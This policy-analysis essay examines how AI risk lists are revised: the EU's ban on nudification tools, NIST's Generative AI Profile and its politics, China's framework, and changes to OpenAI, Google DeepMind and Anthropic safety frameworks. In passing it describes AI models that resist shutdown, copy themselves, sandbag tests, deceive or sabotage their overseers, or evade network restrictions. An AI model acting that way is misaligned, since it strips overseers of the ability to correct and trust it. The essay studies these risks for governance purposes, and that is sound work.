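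Legislators moved quickly from there. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May, and the Council promised in a letter of 13 May to accept the agreed text if Parliament did. Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and the ban applied from 2 December. (The European Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, which does not match these records.)

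The ban covers intimate images of identifiable people made without their explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material. Legislators had to define both without outlawing every image generator. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for making such images. It also breaks the rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A user breaks the rule only by deliberately making the images.

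An image generator that refuses these requests, and whose provider fixes the loopholes that users report, should therefore remain legal, while one that complies whenever a user rewords the request probably would not. The ban also leaves out cartoonish pictures and images made with the person's consent. This precision limits false alarms, but it took several pages of legal text, and "reasonable and adequate" will still need interpretation. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines as the ban took effect. The consultation runs until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before the final guidance was available.

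NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The ten had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. Green members of Parliament, who want tougher enforcement, commissioned the research, and its finding on access covers only the first day of the ban. Still, it shows that even a ban with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover doesn't remove a product by itself.

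Enforcement is also divided. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, describes national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers. Under the Omnibus, however, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. A national authority would usually handle a small undressing app, while the AI Office would normally handle a chatbot like Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reported that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how the apps reach people through their platforms.

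### How much time the Omnibus saved

The revision lag for this ban depends on which event counts as the first public evidence.

| Starting point | Date | Time until the ban applied |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about DeepNude | June 2019 | 7 years and 5 months |
| Images of schoolgirls in Almendralejo | September 2023 | 3 years and 2 months |
| End of the Commission's consultation | 18 July 2025 | 16 months |
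| Grok scandal | Early January 2026 | 11 months |

Strictly, the lag is more than seven years, counted from the DeepNude reports, which showed clearly what the technology could do. That count is a little unfair to the EU, which had no list of banned AI practices to revise until the Act entered into force in August 2024. But 11 months is too generous, because the danger was well known before 2026. The consultation is probably the fairest starting point for judging the revision procedure, because by July 2025 the list existed and the Commission had a warning on file that something was missing from it.

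Legislators moved quickly after January 2026 partly because of the Omnibus. The Commission had proposed it for other reasons, mainly to postpone the high-risk rules before they started to apply on 2 August, so legislators already had a deadline unrelated to intimate images. The Omnibus took 231 days from proposal to signature, compared with about 38 months for the original AI Act.

If the Commission had proposed a separate law in mid-January 2026 and legislators had worked at the pace of the Omnibus, they would have signed it in early September. With the same wait of almost five months before it applied, the ban would have started in late January 2027, nearly two months later than it did. If the Commission had waited for its own review of 20 May before proposing a law, the ban would have started in early June 2027, six months later than it did. Both rough estimates are optimistic, because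 a separate law would have had no August deadline to hurry legislators.

The ban took political pressure as well as an open bill. When the Almendralejo story broke in September 2023, legislators were in the last months of negotiating the AI Act and could have added a ban. They chose not to, and in 2024 they addressed the sharing of such images in a criminal-law directive on violence against women. The Grok scandal later created the political pressure while a suitable bill was open. A less visible danger, or one that emerged in a year without an amending law, would probably have had to wait much longer.

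Using the Omnibus also tied the ban to unrelated changes, because Members of Parliament voted on the whole compromise, including the postponement of the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. These figures are a poor measure of support for the ban, since a member who wanted it might have abstained because of the postponement. For people who worry about high-risk systems, the drawback of this quick route to a ban was that it delayed protections against those systems by another 16 months.

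### Whether open-ended duties can replace longer lists

Supporters of the code's approach can argue that the EU doesn't need to name every risk quickly, because the Act's duty to assess systemic risks applies whether or not the code mentions them. A provider has to consider a new danger as soon as it can reasonably foresee it, without waiting for a review, a negotiation or a vote. Providers also know their models better than legislators do. If officials extended the list after every alarming news story, it would soon contain many minor dangers, and companies might spend time on paperwork about those instead of testing for serious ones.

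The intimate-image case gives this argument some support. Changing the list took 11 months after the Grok scandal, even with strong public pressure and a bill already open. An open-ended duty could have worked sooner if providers had taken it seriously.

But the same case shows that an open-ended duty may achieve little. xAI, Grok's developer, had signed the code's safety and security chapter in July 2025, and the chapter's appendix already mentioned non-consensual intimate images as an example of a risk to consider. Outsiders don't know whether xAI considered it, because the assessment goes to the AI Office. xAI might have concluded that the risk was not specific to the most advanced models. The Commission also could not enforce the duties until August 2026. The case shows that mentioning a risk as an optional example gave the public no reliable protection, but for these reasons it doesn't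 prove that the open-ended duty failed.

OpenAI's treatment of harmful manipulation suggests that putting a risk on the EU code's compulsory list has more effect than the code's general duty to look for other systemic risks. OpenAI left harmful manipulation out of its main safety policy but included it in the framework it wrote to comply with the code. It might have returned to the subject anyway, but the most obvious explanation is that the code required it to. There is no comparable example of a company adding a systemic risk because of the general duty.

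General wording also causes problems when authorities treat it as a reason to wait. The European Commission told people worried about companion chatbots that two existing bans might cover the worst cases, but nobody will know until an authority or a court applies them to a companion chatbot. The same bans looked relevant to undressing tools, and the Commission later concluded that they did not apply.

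The case for naming new risks is therefore stronger, at least for dangers with some public evidence. An open-ended duty is still useful in the months before a risk reaches the list, provided the AI Office checks how companies carry it out. The AI Office already receives their reports, so it could, for example, ask providers why they rejected emotional dependence as a risk and compare the answers. Publishing a yearly summary of the risks providers considered, without company names or technical details, would also help. If several companies independently worried about the same danger, the AI Office would have a good reason to start updating the code.

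## Revising NIST profiles and other voluntary government frameworks

Voluntary guidance is not always updated quickly, though it should be easier to revise than the EU's lists because no parliament has to approve it and no company has to obey it. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote a list of 12 generative AI risks in nine months but has not updated it since July 2024. The White House requested a short deletion a year later, and NIST still had not finished it in the second half of 2026. China's government, by contrast, revised its voluntary framework after 12 months.

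### The core framework and its profiles

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the stable part of the system. It divides its four functions into more detailed outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as having procedures for responding to "a previously unknown risk". Outcomes this general don't go out of date when a new danger appears, but an organisation can't learn from them what the danger is.

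Congress told NIST in 2020 to develop the AI Risk Management Framework and update it periodically. NIST expects to hold a formal review with outside input by 2028, five years after publication. A minor revision would turn version 1.0 into 1.1, and a major one would produce 2.0. NIST can more easily change the Playbook, a companion document that suggests ways to achieve each of the framework's outcomes. It accepts comments on the Playbook at any time and incorporates them twice a year.

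NIST doesn't prescribe a template for profiles, and other bodies can write their own. In January 2025, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also listed a State Department profile on human rights. NIST can cover a new technology by adding a profile, without revising the core text that hundreds of organisations helped to negotiate.

NIST took 18 months to write that core text. It asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December, and discussed two drafts at workshops in March and October 2022. It released the final version on 26 January 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT eight weeks earlier, too late for the drafts to account for its effects.

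### How NIST made the Generative AI Profile

NIST can start a profile on its own initiative or on instruction from the president or Congress. The Generative AI Profile began both ways. NIST announced a public working group on generative AI in June 2023. Four months later, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave NIST 270 days to produce a generative AI "companion resource" to the framework. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calculated the deadline as 26 July 2024.

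The working group was open to the public and met in an online workspace. It concentrated on governance, the origin of digital content, testing before release, and incident disclosure. According to NIST's profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the suggested actions mainly address these four topics. The initial choice of topics therefore influenced which problems got the most practical advice.

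ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, dates the profile's public draft to 29 April 2024. The comment period lasted about five weeks, and commenters could influence the text but not block it. NIST cut the draft's more than 400 suggested actions to just over 200 in the final text. NIST's editorial board approved the profile on 25 July, and NIST published it the next day, on the deadline.

| Step | Date | Time since ChatGPT's release |
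|---|---|---|
| Working group announced | 22 June 2023 | 7 months |
| Executive order signed | 30 October 2023 | 11 months |
| Draft published | 29 April 2024 | 17 months |
| Final profile published | 26 July 2024 | 20 months |

The revision lag was thus about 20 months, and more than half of it had passed before Biden signed the order. The lag would be longer if counted from the release of image generators and earlier language models, which were already public in 2022. But a voluntary profile needs no further legal step, so organisations could use it on the day it came out.

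### The twelve risks

NIST included risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, or outputs that are too uniform
- unhealthy relations between people and AI, such as over-reliance
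- damage to information integrity, including disinformation campaigns
- threats to information security, including help with cyberattacks
- violations of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- untraceable data or components from suppliers

This list is much broader than the EU code's four compulsory risks, and it included some risks early. NIST mentioned "emotional entanglement" with AI systems almost 15 months before the International AI Safety Report's first update gave AI companions their own section. It also listed non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material 28 months before the EU's ban on tools for making them began to apply. NIST's list did not require developers to address any of these risks.

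The profile's clearest omission is loss of control. Biden's order had included models able to evade human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" in its definition of dangerous models. NIST nevertheless left out risks that might arise only in more advanced systems, because it wanted empirical evidence for every entry. It would therefore have to revise the profile once the evidence arrived, and it promised to do so in future versions.

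No such revision had appeared by early December 2026, so parts of the profile are now misleading to a company that relies on it alone. For example, NIST wrote that recent studies had found language models to be of minimal help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine offers. That was a fair summary of the studies it cited in 2024, but by October 2025 three leading developers had added safeguards because of the biological weapons risk.

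### What happened when Trump rescinded the order

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. Three days later he signed a new order on AI, directing agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under the old order if they conflicted with the new policy, according to CounselStack's copy. The core framework had a statute behind it, but the profile's only explicit mandate was the rescinded order.

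In June 2026, NIST's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offered the profile to organisations that wanted to identify generative AI risks. Since January 2025, NIST had removed the page's sentence linking the profile to Biden's order and its reference to the State Department's human-rights profile. The profile itself had not changed, and its publication record, Autio, Schwartz and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), still cited Biden's order in April 2026.

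Rescinding the order did not withdraw the guidance written under it, but it removed the only deadline that had ever applied to the profile. This may help explain why NIST has not produced a second version.

### The instruction to remove three subjects

Trump's January order also required an AI action plan within 180 days, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the order. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, one day late. *2025 AI Action Plan*, AGORA's copy of the text, recommends that the Commerce Department, through NIST, revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

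The government's stated reason was free speech. It argued that because AI will have a large role in education, work and the media, developers should build it with freedom of expression in mind and federal policy should not interfere with that. It also wanted the AI that federal agencies buy to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". The argument is a serious one, because even voluntary guidance can put pressure on companies if regulators and customers treat it as the standard of good practice. A company trying to show it has reduced misinformation, for example, may end up suppressing lawful opinions.

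Civil-rights and digital-rights groups opposed the change. Critics argue that false or biased outputs can hurt people whatever the government's politics. They say a hiring tool that works badly for one group of applicants is defective, and developers have to test for the defect before they can fix it. The critics also see a contradiction in defending free speech by telling a technical agency which subjects it may not mention.

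The government's reason is most convincing for misinformation, because someone has to decide what is false and may decide wrongly. It applies much less to climate change, since measuring how much electricity a data centre uses does not restrict what a model or its users can say.

The instruction's effect depends on how broadly NIST reads it. In the core framework, one affected passage recommends that experts in "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" help design systems. Deleting it would change whom organisations consult but would not remove a harm from a list. The plan doesn't mention the Generative AI Profile by name. If NIST applied the instruction there too, it could delete only the word "misinformation" from the entry on information integrity. On the broadest reading, it might drop that entry and those on bias and environmental impacts, which together make up a quarter of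 the list.

NIST's procedure did not require the White House to show that any of the three dangers had become smaller or that the evidence for them was wrong. The Commission must show something similar before it removes a use from the EU's high-risk list. A president can seek to add a risk by setting NIST a deadline, as Biden did, or to remove one by instruction, as Trump did. NIST may consult the public on the new wording, but by then the White House has already made the main decision.

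Yet removal has not been quick either. NIST said on its page in June 2026 that version 1.0 "is being revised". In August, a NIST notice above the unchanged 2023 text repeated the action plan's instruction and announced that a revised version was in progress. No new version appears to have come out by early December, more than 16 months after the plan. NIST may be combining the deletions with a larger technical update, but it has not explained the delay. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an independent reference page, found no announced timeline even for a draft.

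### New guidance since 2025

NIST has been more active outside the core framework. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for cyber defence, and attacks that use AI. The document is formally a profile of NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, but according to the accounting firm KPMG, NIST meant organisations to use it together with the AI framework. On 7 April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. A concept note comes before the first draft, so that profile will probably take some time to finish.

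On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. The newest documents therefore use "SI" where readers would expect "AI". The order did not change existing legal definitions, and at least one old title was still in use the next day. On 30 September, NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017 and has since been renamed, still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework".

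The most important addition concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. NSA (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant real-world actions that the user did not intend. For example, an agent might get around network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into other systems. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the practices are voluntary and particularly concern unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

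These practices cover much of the danger that NIST had left out of the Generative AI Profile as too speculative. The evidence met the standard, but the government responded in a separate document, so an organisation that consults only the framework and its profile would still find no entry for loss of control.

Several other documents were at earlier stages. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop where more than 400 people discussed AI incidents. The report, published on 2 November, mostly identifies future work, including an update to NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents. A week later, NIST (2026) published a draft revision of its classification of attacks on AI systems, with a new index of attacks on agents. On 24 November, NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to ask for comments on how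 to measure "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its users.

| Document | Starting point | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile | Executive order, October 2023 | Published July 2024, never revised |
| Core framework revision | Action plan, July 2025 | In progress, no public draft |
| Critical-infrastructure profile | Concept note, April 2026 | No final text |
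| Practices for agent incidents | Joint work by three agencies | Published October 2026 |
| Classification of attacks on AI | Earlier editions of January 2024 and March 2025 | New draft, comments until 18 December |
| Guidance on measuring uplift | Draft, November 2026 | Open for comment |

The classification of attacks has been updated most regularly. NIST puts the year in the document's number and has prepared a new edition every 15 to 20 months. It could do the same with the Generative AI Profile, but that may be harder, because attacks on software are less political than bias or misinformation and specialists can usually demonstrate a new attack.

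### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is also voluntary. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, issued the first version on 9 September 2024. This version divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as flawed data or models that nobody can explain, and those that come from its use, such as cyberattacks or help with weapons. It already mentioned that future AI might escape human control.

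Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and added a third group of risks for the wider consequences of using AI, including effects on employment, the environment and people's social behaviour. It placed more emphasis on dependence on human-like chatbots, the spread of flaws through open models, and the loss of control over knowledge about weapons. It also added principles for grading a risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, whereas NIST's profile has no comparable scale.

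The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, supervised the revision. The national cyber emergency response centre led the drafting, with research institutes and companies. Neither version appears to have had a public draft, so outside experts could contribute only if the organisers invited them, whereas anyone could comment on NIST's profile.

This closed procedure produced a second version within about a year, while NIST's open procedure has not produced one in more than two years. But it leaves no public record of which risks the drafters rejected or who objected. The government's political interests also influence the list. The first version included the use of AI for "cognitive warfare" and treated harmful information as a security problem, so China's authorities were keeping false content on their list while the White House wanted it removed from NIST's.

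Listing a risk in a voluntary framework can also help prepare for a binding rule. In December 2025, three months after version 2.0 of the framework drew attention to emotional dependence, the Cyberspace Administration published draft regulations on human-like chatbots. This is weak evidence that the framework caused the regulations, because the same regulator was behind both. But it shows that a legal proposal can follow a voluntary list quickly when one authority controls both.

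### Whether voluntary status makes revision faster

Because NIST profiles are voluntary, they are ready for use as soon as NIST publishes them, with no equivalent of the EU's objection period of three to six months. US agencies also don't have to follow the formal rule-making procedure when they issue guidance, so NIST can shorten or skip a consultation.

The earlier stages are no faster. NIST took 270 days to write the Generative AI Profile after Biden's order, while the EU took 231 days for the Omnibus, which is binding law. The comparison slightly favors the EU, because NIST was writing a new document and the Omnibus mostly amended an old one. But it suggests that a deadline affects speed more than legal form does. NIST finished the profile on the exact day of its only deadline. Neither the core revision nor the promised update to the profile has a public deadline.

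The lack of legal force also makes it easier to name risks early, as it does for the International AI Safety Report, and may explain how "emotional entanglement" got onto NIST's list. But nobody outside NIST can force an update when the evidence changes. NIST planned to work with specialists to measure the framework's effectiveness and to use the results in revisions. Those results would be valuable because downloading a profile doesn't prove that a company changed anything. A fixed yearly review of the profile, with published reasons for every risk added or removed, would take little effort and make neglect and political deletions easier to see.

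### When a law refers to a NIST document

A voluntary document can acquire legal effects when another body's rule refers to it. One example is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets the state's attorney general sue over certain harmful uses of AI, such as systems that a company intentionally designs to encourage self-harm. The most serious violations carry penalties of up to $200,000 each.

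The Act protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with "the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework. A revision by NIST therefore changes the standard for this defence without a vote by the Texas legislature. If NIST published a revised profile next month that added loss of control and dropped information integrity, Texas companies relying on the profile for their defence would have to look at the new list straight away.

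Revising the core framework alone would not alter the profile that the Act names. If NIST reissued the profile with "super intelligence" in its title, a court might have to decide whether it was still a version of the same document. The new list would automatically become an option under the Act, but a company that disliked it could choose a different recognised framework, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

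When a federal agency incorporates an outside publication into a regulation, usually only the edition it approved is binding, and later revisions don't count until the agency changes the rule. This prevents NIST, or a president instructing NIST, from changing legal requirements just by revising a publication, but it can also leave companies bound to an outdated text for years.

An authority whose rules automatically adopt new versions of a NIST document can suspend those updates, as the Defense Department has done. The standard cybersecurity clause in defence contracts requires contractors to follow whichever version of a NIST security standard, SP 800-171, is in effect when the government invites bids. NIST issued a third revision on 14 May 2024, which would have applied to new contracts at once. Twelve days earlier, the department had changed the clause to keep contractors on the second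 revision. Companies and assessors got more time to prepare, but those contracts did not include the new version's improvements. An authority that uses an AI profile could suspend automatic updates in the same way.

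## How developers revise their own risk categories and thresholds

AI developers can change their safety frameworks without government approval, and Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years. Most of the companies' revisions changed how they measure or handle known dangers, while new categories have taken much longer to add. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, after OpenAI had tracked a similar risk for 16 months and dropped it.

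### Who decides, and what a company must publish

OpenAI reviews its Preparedness Framework at least once a year. Proposed changes go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff from different parts of the company. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, so the group can advise against a looser threshold but can't block it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

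OpenAI has a separate procedure for revising its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to meet its legal duties. The advisory group, top executives and five named officers, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, can propose a change. Nobody outside the company has that right. The legal department runs the process and presents material changes to the board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported that the Financial Times had described OpenAI's preparedness team as disbanded in July, which OpenAI denied.

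Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. In April 2026, Anthropic let the trust request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives people outside management a way to challenge a risk assessment, but not a veto over thresholds.

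Some developers now also face outside requirements to publish or explain changes to their frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to have a framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Signatories of the EU code must also assess their framework every year, or sooner if a serious incident or a change in their models gives them reason to doubt it. They must send the AI Office any update within five business days of confirming it, with a changelog that explains how and why they changed the framework.

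Neither set of rules stops a developer from loosening a threshold, and both let it explain the change afterwards. A company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 10 March that would have crossed the old one, and publish its justification under California's law on 31 March. Much also depends on which changes count as "material", and the company is the first to judge that. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance around the world.

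The duties also apply only to the document a company uses for legal compliance. OpenAI's two frameworks define severe harm very differently. In the Preparedness Framework it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the legal framework it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the company could rewrite it without having to justify the change under Senate Bill 53, as long as the legal framework stayed accurate.

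### OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. In the revision of 15 April 2025, OpenAI introduced five criteria and required a risk to meet all of them:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable way in which the capability could lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
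- Severe: the harm would reach the level of thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause it on that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the process has begun.

These criteria favour sudden disasters over gradual harm. Widespread emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, might eventually damage many lives, but it would probably fail the last criterion because people could still respond as the evidence grew. If so, it would not become a tracked category, however many people it affected.

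OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories because, in its view, the risk did not fit the criteria and many of the problems needed solutions across society. It didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations. The change also removed a possible obstacle to releases, because the old rules barred OpenAI from releasing a model that scored above "medium" after safeguards. It had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion in 2024.

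The update also removed that release limit. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the update, with some praising the clearer categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Under the new text, a fine-tuned version of a model below the "high" threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. Without the medium limit, a model with high capability still needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, but release now depends on a judgement about whether those safeguards are good enough rather than on a fixed limit on the model's risk rating.

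The revision also created research categories, for dangers that OpenAI takes seriously but does not think meet all five criteria. There are five:

| Research category | What OpenAI is concerned about | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | A model carries out a long harmful plan without human direction | A report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also highly capable in a tracked category |
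| Sandbagging | A model does worse in tests than in real use | Better tests, or a cautious estimate of its true ability |
| Autonomous replication | A model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | A model deceives or sabotages the systems that oversee it | Safeguards that still work if it does |
| Nuclear and radiological | A model helps someone develop such weapons | Stronger safeguards, after consulting the US government |

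A research category has no capability threshold, but the advisory group reviews new findings and can recommend a change. This is a sensible way to start work on a risk before good tests exist, but it also means a risk can be downgraded because it is hard to measure, without being any less dangerous. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of the tracked categories because the necessary knowledge is classified and outsiders can't fully study the risk, even though it thought nuclear weapons would probably cause much more harm than radiological ones.

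OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. thezvi considered OpenAI's own list of changes incomplete and warned readers not to rely on it. Readers may therefore notice a loosened rule only if they compare the two versions line by line.

As of early December 2026, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework appears to be the latest it has published. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "critical" level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model to reach that level, in cybersecurity, using the wording of the 2025 threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

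The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described many of the new safeguards and promised to "evolve" the framework, partly because of the July agent break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to deployment. OpenAI thus changed its practice within weeks but did not revise the framework, which was supposed to change first.

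### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework. The first, in May 2024, had separate domains for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Autonomy is no longer a main domain. In February 2025 the company added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model pretends to share its developers' goals, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*.

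Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which it classes as a form of misuse. The company based the threshold on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. Two months earlier, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had required signatories to assess a similar risk. Google had signed the code, so legal duties may have influenced the timing.

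Google DeepMind (2025) also expanded its treatment of misalignment to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The previous version had focused on signs that a model could reason deceptively. The new one linked misalignment to the ability to speed up AI research, because a developer is likely to give such a model an important role in building its successors. Google DeepMind therefore extended its safety reviews beyond public releases to large internal deployments of these models. This closed a gap, since a model can do damage inside a company before any customer uses it.

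In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked" capability levels, which call for a proportionate response to significant risks before a model reaches a critical level. It set them for CBRN threats and for machine-learning research and misalignment, including one for stealth and situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. It set none for cyber or harmful manipulation. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including criminal ones. Version 3.1 is the latest in Google DeepMind's published list and appears to have still been in force in December.

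### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, matched capability levels with levels of protection called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Readers could therefore tell in advance what Anthropic had promised to do.

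Anthropic found parts of this system hard to follow. In October 2024, it disclosed four small failures to meet the letter of its policy. For example, it had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work. The change may have improved the tests, but it also left more time for a dangerous ability to appear between them.

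Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels. A model reaches the lower level if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it can dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

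Six weeks later, on 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the next safety level in version 2.2. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days after version 2.2 took effect, the company released Claude Opus 4 under that safety level.

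The largest rewrite came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic still summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic organised the new version around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and moved its notes on AI Safety Levels to an appendix. This structure replaced the earlier promise to pause unilaterally.

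In return, outsiders gained more information. The risk reports cover all of Anthropic's deployed models, whereas a threshold shows only whether a model has crossed it. But the roadmap's goals are easier to change than the old commitments. By 2 April Anthropic had achieved two of the goals. One was to launch some ambitious research projects, and Anthropic had replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

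Version 3.1, published the same day, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But any company can do that, and the original commitment was valuable because it limited this company's choice over whether to pause. Anthropic's chief executive seems to recognise the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing "(or required)" to hold back a model that looks unsafe.

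Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the current policy when Anthropic updated its page on 2 December. Anthropic kept the new structure and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### Whether company frameworks adapt fastest

The table compares the main changes. Where a change concerns a particular risk, the last column shows the time between an earlier framework that covered the risk and the change. The earlier framework is Anthropic's first policy (September 2023) for Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework for deceptive models, and OpenAI's December 2023 framework for the other risks. Researchers had described many of these dangers even earlier, so the true lags for those are longer.

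| Change | Direction | Stated reason | Evidence cited | Time since the earlier framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Looser | Does not fit the new criteria | General research and misuse reports, no persuasion scores | 16 months |
| OpenAI gives AI self-improvement its own category, April 2025 | Redefined | A distinct risk that needs separate tests | No specific test results | 16 months |
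| OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological risks to research, April 2025 | Looser | Outsiders cannot fully study them | Secrecy and physical barriers to making weapons | 16 months |
| Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, September 2025 | Stricter | Misuse could cause severe harm on a large scale | Its own research on manipulation | 21 months |
| Google DeepMind extends its misalignment rules, September 2025 | Stricter | Models might interfere with human control | Possible future scenarios | 7 months |
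| Google DeepMind adds a level for stealth, April 2026 | Stricter | To act before a model reaches a critical level | Threat modelling | 14 months |
| Anthropic adds a state-weapons threshold, March 2025 | Stricter | To clarify when stronger safeguards apply | None in its public log | 18 months |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from a security standard, May 2025 | Looser | Described only as a minor revision | None in its public log | Not a new risk |
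| Anthropic replaces its promise to pause, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Competitors might continue without safeguards | Experience with earlier versions | Not a new risk |
| Anthropic clarifies its AI research threshold, April 2026 | Redefined | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Readers' comments | 28 months |
| Anthropic revises its chemical and biological threshold, May 2026 | Redefined | To match the threat more closely | None in its public log | 32 months |

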